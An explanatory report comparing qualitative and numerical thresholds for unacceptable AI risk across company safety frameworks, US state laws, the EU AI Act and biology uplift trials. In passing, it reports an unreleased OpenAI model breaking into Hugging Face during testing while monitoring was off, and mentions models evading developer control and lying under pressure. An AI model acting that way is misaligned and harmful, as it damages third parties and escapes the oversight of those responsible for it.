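# Qualitative and quantitative definitions of unacceptable AI risk

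## What is the difference between defining unacceptable AI risk in words and in numbers?

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the governments that regulate them, have to decide how much danger from a model is too much. Some state the limit in words, for example that a model must not give "significant" help to an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon. Others set a number, such as a score on a test, an amount of computing power, or a yearly probability of harm. Most of the vocabulary comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long used numerical limits. Limits for AI are still mostly written in words, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' safety policies typically contain no explicit quantitative limit on risk.

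### Hazard, risk and threshold

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes both definitions from international safety standards. A live cable is the same hazard whether it is in a locked cabinet or lying across a footpath, but the risk is much higher on the footpath.

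The distinction matters for AI because developers can measure a model's capabilities much more easily than their consequences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. A model may be very good at finding software flaws, but whether that skill leads to damage depends on who gets access to the model, whom they attack and how well the targets defend themselves.

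For deliberate misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this into a formula:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $60 million, and the model accounts for $40 million of it. If the developer instead offers the same model only to a few vetted customers, the model adds less to expected harm, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

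A threshold is a limit set in advance that, when crossed, calls for safeguards, a delay or a halt. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tracks, what its limits are and what it does when it reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes the usual sequence. The developer tests whether a model is approaching a threshold. If it is, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and adds protections against misuse. If those measures cannot contain the risk, the developer stops deployment or development. Not every framework includes conditions for stopping. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count of twelve policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight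 set conditions for halting development.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without a threshold for unacceptable risk set in advance, decisions about safety measures tend to become ad hoc and are made when a finished model is waiting for release.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, publicly agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. ("Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models at the time.) Four more had joined by December 2025, by METR's count. In the text archived by AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories promise to set thresholds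 at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promise to explain how they chose these thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close a model is to a breach. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it does not require a number. A signatory may base its threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or something else. The text also does not specify which risks are intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, while company frameworks concentrate on the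 first two.

At the same summit, 27 nations and the European Union announced that they would work on thresholds too. Two years later there was still no common threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that company thresholds differed in scope, specificity and the dangers they covered, and that many companies relied on internal tests that outsiders could not check.

### What a threshold can measure

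A compute threshold applies a rule to every model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^25. The EU's AI Act uses one, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than people used to assume, and that a compute threshold may also cover large models that are harmless.

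Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are the most common type in company frameworks, and the Forum regards them as a workable compromise because capability is closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. They don't account for anything that happens after release.

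With an outcome threshold, the developer starts with the event it wants to prevent. It might name a prolonged blackout caused by an attack on a power grid, write out scenarios in which an attacker uses the model to cause one, and test whether the model enables any scenario that the attacker could not carry out without it. Anterola and colleagues use "outcome-based" a little differently, for thresholds that depend on the extra harm a model causes. They point out that a model can cross a capability threshold without crossing an outcome threshold for the same danger, so two companies with the same model and test results may have to apply different safeguards, depending on which kind of threshold they use.

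Risk thresholds directly limit the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Such thresholds come closest to what people worry about, but they are the hardest to apply because someone has to estimate the likelihood. Koessler and colleagues suggest using them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues adopt this idea.

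A few proposals fit none of these types. For example, Anterola and colleagues saw no single path to harm that they could model for AI that automates AI research, so they based their threshold on the observed rate of AI progress.

### Words and numbers, vague and precise

People often treat the choice between words and numbers as a choice between vagueness and precision. Jackson and colleagues write that the phrase "meaningful uplift" correctly identifies a concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. (Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than without it.) The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, grades AI companies, also lists missing quantitative thresholds among the weaknesses of company frameworks, along with a lack of independent audits and clear decision authority.

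Critics of the phrase "meaningful uplift" are right that people can apply it inconsistently, but numbers are only one possible way to fix that. Here, a definition is vague if informed people given the same facts can reach different conclusions when applying it, and precise if they reach the same one. A definition can be vague or precise whether or not it contains a number.

There is some evidence that experts do not equate verifiable thresholds with numerical ones. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average score, 1.56. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers drew the largest share of neutral answers, 32.2%,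 though this is weak evidence of opposition to numbers, since a neutral answer may just mean "it depends".

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of definition. The wordings are illustrations.

| | Vague: informed people can disagree | Precise: informed people agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | "The model gives non-experts significant uplift." | "The model completes the whole task unaided." |
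| **Numbers** | "The model adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe." | "The model scores at least 80% on version 2 of the test, with one attempt per question and no internet access." |

One definition in words is "significant uplift". Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a consensus among developers that the danger begins when a model "significantly" enables non-experts to create biological threats, compared with other resources they could use. If novices in a trial completed 30% of the steps of a laboratory procedure without the model and 45% with it, one assessor might call the improvement significant because the completion rate rose by half. Another might disagree because neither group produced anything. Both would accept the figures but disagree about what counts as significant, so more data of the same sort would not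 reconcile them.

People may also disagree about what to compare a new model with. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models as baselines. A new model adds almost nothing compared with a rival's model that already helps people cause harm a great deal. If every company makes that comparison, the total risk can rise even though the increase from each new model looks negligible.

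A definition without numbers can be precise enough to determine whether an AI system meets it. One example is "completes the whole task unaided." Anterola and colleagues draw on tests in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, and anyone who reads the log can see whether an agent reached the end without human help. A careful drafter would make the phrase more precise by adding whether one success in a hundred attempts is enough.

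A test score is precise only if the developer fixes the version of the test, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the method of marking. Changing any of these can move the same model across the 80% threshold. Even when they are fixed, the score may be a poor guide to danger. Jackson and colleagues warn that tests can lump different abilities together and that models increasingly reach the top of the scale, after which the score no longer separates them. A measure can also become a less useful guide once people aim at it, which is known as a Goodhart effect.

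The yearly probability looks like the most exact entry in the table. It is vague only in the loose sense that people will agree on what 1 in 10,000 means but disagree about whether a given model exceeds it. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that the world loses about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. They treat the 16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. Two competent analysts can therefore start with very different estimates of the harm that exists without AI, before they assess the model. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit.

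Better data could make a probability limit precise without changing its wording, as accident records and well-understood failures have done for aircraft, but data can't make a word like "significant" precise.

### Four tests for a threshold

The difference between the two kinds of definition matters more if companies are likely to operate close to the limit of acceptable risk. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued from industrial accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl that organisations under competitive pressure drift towards the limit of safe operation. He also argued that when several safeguards overlap, one can fail without visible effect, so nobody notices how near the limit is. His main remedy was to make the limits explicit and visible to the people working near them.

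A threshold that is to do this job for AI developers has to pass four tests.

1. Can the developer predict the verdict in advance? A company planning a model needs to know which results would count as a crossing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a grading of twelve frameworks, gave a median score of 18% and found that vague commitments make company decisions difficult to predict.
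2. Would independent assessors agree? If the verdict changes with the assessor, a company can choose its assessor, and nobody outside can show that it has broken its promise.
3. Does the line track the danger? Models that cross it should be more dangerous than models that don't, under the conditions in which people will really use them.
4. Does it give warning before a model crosses it? The Seoul signatories promised to monitor their distance from a breach, and distance is what gives them time to act. Strong security around a model's weights, for example, can take a long time to build.

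A definition that does well on one test often does badly on another. A count of training operations does very well on prediction, agreement and warning, but badly on danger. A yearly probability of catastrophe has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. "Completes the whole task unaided" is easy to agree on, but it may give no warning, because a model that fails at the last step and one that fails at the first both count as not having crossed the line. Recording how many steps each model completed would restore the warning, but it would also bring back a number.

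## How do developers and laws word the line today?

Biological weapons are the easiest place to start a comparison because all nine developers that METR credits with capability thresholds cover them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they could not have got otherwise) to novices that enables them to create a known threat. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets the line at uplift to people with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

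All three wordings are vague qualitative definitions because they rely on the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". Google DeepMind's comes closest to the formula for expected harm, but it has no figure for how much harm counts as severe. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to METR, the company derives them by working out how a model could lead to severe harm and then listing the minimum abilities the model would need.

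The companies are more specific about the baseline they compare a model with. OpenAI's is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its threshold on novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline rules out comparisons with a competitor's latest model, but it will get harder to apply. Anyone running a trial in 2027 with OpenAI's baseline, for example, will have to recreate what a novice could do with the tools of 2021.

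In the Frontier AI Framework that METR compared in December 2025, Meta instead sets its critical threshold at the point where a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threat scenarios, such as a small group of low-skilled people consistently carrying out complex laboratory protocols. If Meta cannot mitigate the risk at that point, it stops development. Whether a model meets this test can depend on what other companies have built. If two companies finish equally capable models in the same week, either model would enable the scenario without the other, so arguably neither does so uniquely. Once one of them is on the market, the other company has an even stronger case that its own model falls below the threshold. Meta's high and moderate thresholds are again based on degrees of uplift rather than on a seemingly yes-or-no test.

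### Tasks instead of adjectives

Some thresholds name a task or job that the model has to do. In 2025 Anthropic's upper threshold for weapons was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic has since replaced that threshold, and last revised the new wording in May 2026. A model now crosses the line if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon should be able to cause harm comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

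Two biologists could still disagree about whether a model can stand in for such a specialist. Unlike a disagreement over the word "substantial", this one is about a fact, so evidence could bring them closer together. But nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would mean letting a team build the weapon.

OpenAI defines its upper capability level by tasks a model can complete. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as something that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open unprecedented new ones. Those descriptions are loose, but the thresholds under them are more precise. A model can reach Critical in biology by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention" once connected to the right equipment. The cybersecurity threshold uses the same phrase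 for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". An evaluator can tell from a log whether a person intervened, but not how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

OpenAI has already had to apply the cybersecurity wording. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet it, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. This conclusion required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, so a threshold defined in words can lead to a decision that burdens the company. However, this is only one case, and OpenAI was assessing its own model.

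The current wording may not last. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. The reasons were Astra and an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the unreleased model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Better wording would not have helped with that mistake, because a developer that misjudges a model's abilities will also misjudge whether it meets any capability threshold.

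### The case for leaving numbers out

Anthropic's policy originally contained more numbers than it does now. The first version, in 2023, specified tests in advance, called for a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and a threshold, and required evaluations at fixed intervals. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the prespecified tests and the buffer. It said that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be stricter than the real threshold of concern, and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Microsoft similarly says it uses "qualitative capability thresholds" because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing.

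These are reasonable points about tests that age quickly, but the old numbers helped Anthropic identify its own lapses. In a review published on its page of policy updates when it dropped the numbers, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and, in one area, had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Both lapses were minor, but comparable ones would be hard to find if the policy had only promised to test "regularly". By February 2026, Anthropic had written that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

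That threshold is now the most quantitative in the policy, because doubling the pace of AI progress is one way to cross it. Anthropic has reworded it twice since February 2026, in April and July, both times to clarify what doubling means.

xAI went furthest towards numbers. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, as the two developers whose policies lean heavily on quantitative benchmarks. In xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model is fit for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", which are requests, for instance about weapons, that it should refuse. A second ceiling requires it to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

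If xAI asks its model 1,000 restricted questions, the model passes if it answers 49 and fails if it answers 50. Anyone who has the questions and the marking rules would reach the same verdict. However, the ceiling measures how reliably the model refuses, and gives little information about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, or how dangerous the 49 answers are. The commitment is also less strict than the number suggests, because in the passage METR quotes, xAI describes its quantitative thresholds as ones it "may utilize".

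### When are the safeguards good enough?

Crossing a capability threshold calls for safeguards first, and for a halt only if those safeguards fall short. A framework therefore also needs a second line that defines how much protection is enough, and this line is usually vaguer than the first.

OpenAI's standard is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this "super vague" and objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. Anthropic wants developers to make "a strong argument" that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. It concedes that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model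 has passed a threshold.

Anthropic would prefer independent bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic recommends the standard of a strong argument to the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow it if others don't. The one exception is that it has promised to delay development until it meets the standard if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

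OpenAI describes its procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it wrote to comply with new laws. Test results can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". When in doubt, it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it couldn't show otherwise. This rule is sensible and makes a vague threshold stricter in practice, but outsiders still can't predict when OpenAI will consider itself in doubt.

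### Deaths and dollars in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's governance framework repeats both figures but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries.

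The statute gives a number for how severe the harm must be, but its only standard for likelihood is "foreseeable and material". Investigators could count the victims after a disaster, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model before one happens, when experts can still disagree about whether the risk is material.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, describe the thresholds they use to identify models that pose a catastrophic risk, and follow what they have written. It doesn't ban such models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that the maximum fine for breaking one's own framework is $1 million per violation, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to stay vague. A company that promises to act on "significant" uplift can argue that almost any result falls short of it, which is harder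 to do with a promise to act at a score of 80%.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk" of such harm. The bill therefore set a full legal limit on acceptable risk, defining severity with numbers and likelihood with the word "unreasonable". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments modeled on California's law.

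The companies have not adopted these figures as their own. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition. It covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for legal compliance, and notes that the definitions in its Preparedness Framework may differ from the legal ones. The framework sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

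An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would thus count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of one under either company's voluntary policy. The companies have a fair reason for this, since they wrote their policies for the very worst outcomes, while the legislature wrote for a wider range. But readers can't assume that "catastrophic" means the same thing in a company's policy as it does in law.

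### The European Union's two approaches

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a list of practices that the European Commission describes as posing "unacceptable risk". A company that engages in one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans differ in how much judgment they require. One covers systems that manipulate people into decisions that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The Commission's guidelines list factors to weigh, such as how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the victims are, but set no numerical threshold. Another bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. It has no numerical threshold either, but a company knows whether it is collecting images this way.

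The prohibitions concern particular uses of AI. For the most capable general-purpose models, developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which lets them draw the line themselves within certain rules. Signatories define tiers for each systemic risk based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, signatories can define other criteria. They must explain and justify how they use the tiers or criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not go ahead.

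The rule about an unreached tier is the most useful of these rules for warning, because it requires developers to define the next threshold before a model reaches it. The requirement that tiers be "measurable" has turned out to be less demanding than it sounds. OpenAI says that its tiers quantify what models can do, but the published descriptions contain no quantities. In cybersecurity, the second of three tiers begins at "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and the example is a model that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation because it says its approach is still exploratory. It may have exact cut-offs behind its descriptions, since it says that it sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold, but readers of the document can't check a model against them.

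The wordings fit into the two-by-two table as follows.

| Developer or law | Decisive wording | Place in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" | Words, vague |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | replaces a world-leading specialist | Words, closer to precise |
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Words, vague, with a fixed baseline |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology) | full cycle "without human intervention" | Words, precise |
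| Google DeepMind | additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Words, vague, with a fixed baseline |
| Meta | "uniquely enable" | Words, vague |
| xAI | answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Numbers, precise |
| California | "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Numbers, vague before an incident |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | "unreasonable risk" of 100 casualties or $1 billion | Numbers, vague before an incident |
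| EU ban on manipulation | "significant harm" | Words, vague |
| EU ban on scraping faces | "untargeted scraping" | Words, precise |

The EU Code has no row because it specifies what kind of line developers should draw but doesn't draw one itself. Most of the precise entries concern something a system or company itself did or failed to do, such as finishing a task alone or answering a question. Most of the vague ones concern how much a model adds to what other people can do, or how likely they are to do it. These are the risks that worry people most, and nobody has yet found wording for them that is both precise and widely accepted.

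### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, is the most detailed attempt to measure how well company frameworks do this. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages it rested on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

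Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. This is a good answer to the complaint that the standard is impossibly high, because each of those practices already appeared in at least one company's documents, though it doesn't prove that one company could adopt them all at once.

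The best-practice score was lowest, at 39%, for how companies analyse risk and decide what is acceptable. Within that category, every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which the researchers describe as the maximum risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. They want companies to translate this tolerance into paired conditions, so that when a measurable sign of danger reaches one level, a measurable protection must reach another. For example, a company might require that if a model passes a given score on a virology test, its filters must stop a given share of harmful requests. The frameworks instead used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

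The researchers specify that such conditions could be "quantitative or qualitative". Their ideal tolerance is numerical, but they object to the thresholds because they are vague, so a precise condition in words would have met their objection.

The scores have limits, several of which the researchers list. The researchers graded documents, and a company may act more or less carefully than its document suggests. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and scoring took some subjective judgement. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Someone who believes that nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe won't see a problem with a low mark for failing to state one, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, the grading shows that an outsider who reads the frameworks closely can't work out how much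 risk any of these companies will accept.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI is rewriting its own, so the individual scores are out of date. The finding on risk tolerance has held up better. Anthropic's current policy calls for periodic reports on the overall level of risk, but it still doesn't specify a probability that would be too high. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found a similar gap, but its grades cover much more than the frameworks, so they can't show whether the median of 18% has risen or fallen.

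## Can a developer tell when a model gives "significant uplift"?

Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Its use in real decisions is among the easiest to trace, because the company has published much of what it measured and concluded. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a human uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. A much larger trial followed that summer, but in February 2026 Anthropic still could not say whether its best models had reached the threshold.

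### What the phrase leaves open

Before testing a model, an evaluator has to decide who is being helped, what task they are attempting, what they could have done without the model, how much improvement counts as significant, and what evidence would show that improvement.

Developers agree most about whose uplift to measure. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus on measuring help to low-skilled people, and several companies add separate thresholds for people with PhDs. A forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, criticises the focus on novices, arguing that experts will get dangerous help first, so trials of novices will reveal the danger late, if at all. By contrast, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which would make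 inexperience a weak protection.

Replacing "significant" with a number would help only if the developer also said how to calculate the uplift. A model that raises novices' success rate from 1% to 3% triples the rate but adds only two successes per hundred people, while one that raises it from 40% to 70% less than doubles the rate but adds thirty.

The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of test because one result is unlikely to establish whether a model gives significant uplift. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

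### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a model's uplift counts as significant. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a task with the tools of 2023, 15% can do it with models already on the market, and 18% can do it with a new model. The success rate with the new model is 3.6 times the rate with 2023 tools, but only 1.2 times the rate with existing models. Anthropic's 2023 baseline would give roughly the larger figure. Amazon's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it in May 2025, compared a model with "other publicly available research or tools", which could give the smaller one.

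The Forum warns that a baseline fixed to one year may become too inflexible as other risks change. A fixed baseline measures how much AI as a whole has raised the danger, which a government would want to know, while a current baseline measures how much safer the world would be if this one company withheld its model.

A company can report both, as Anthropic did in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026. It judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible", whether measured as the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose or as the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Reporting both informs readers well, but a threshold still has to specify which one counts when they differ.

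In practice, researchers approximate a fixed baseline by blocking AI tools for the comparison group, but that group can still use everything else people have put online since the baseline year.

### What the trials measured

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document of test results. For one test, it gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had one of the two models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. All participants still made critical errors.

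Anthropic had put numbers on its vague threshold for this trial. It considered the risk acceptable if uplift was 2.8 times or less, and thought that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. It didn't say what to conclude in between. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, points out that the upper figure was impossible to reach. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have been an uplift of only 4 times. According to a reply quoted in the commentary, the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out", but the evaluators used several other measures. When a limit is set as a multiple, whether a model can reach it depends on how well people do without the model, which nobody knows until the trial is over.

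The groups were also too small to establish whether Opus 4's true multiple was above or below 2.8. Each average had a margin of 13 points. If those margins describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3.

A second kind of trial uses biology questions and coding tasks that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement, is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4, and the difference is about 12 percentage points, so a developer that wrote "4 times" into its framework would have to specify which calculation it meant. But on one set of long-form virology tasks, people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, which the paper treats as similar.

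Neither kind of trial tests whether people can do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier hands-on studies as rare, with ten participants or fewer, and reports a much larger one run with Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers). Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced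 them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Because so few finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI | Uncertainty |
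|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a plan, Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 times the score | ±13 and ±11 points on the two scores |
| Writing a plan, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 times the score | ±13 points on each score |
| Biology tasks at a computer | about 5% | over 17% | 4.16 times the odds | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Laboratory, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |
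| Laboratory, typical single task | (model estimate) | (model estimate) | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |

AI helped a lot with written tasks but little, if at all, with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the questions in most biology tests. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

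Anthropic has also tested people with PhDs, for its higher threshold on novel weapons. In a trial reported in February 2026, they had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided that an average of at least 1.8 critical failures would count as evidence that a model was below the threshold. The average was 5.6, which was a clear result. Trials with novices are harder to interpret because their results fall much closer to wherever the line might be.

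### Two verdicts from one trial

The laboratory trial can be used to argue either for or against extra safeguards on the models of mid-2025. Opponents can point out that fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, and supporters can answer that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports both that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks and that the results suggest a positive trend.

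The word "significant" makes this disagreement worse because it has two meanings. In statistics, an effect is significant if chance is unlikely to explain it, while in a safety framework, help is significant if it is large enough to matter. Because statistical significance depends partly on sample size, a small trial can miss help that matters, and a very large one can detect help too small to matter.

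Anthropic's figure of 2.8 times would bring the two sides closer together. The top of the estimated range is 2.62, so someone who accepted 2.8 as the threshold could conclude that these models probably fell below it for these novices. People could still dispute whether 2.8 is the right threshold, but they would be disagreeing about a specific number.

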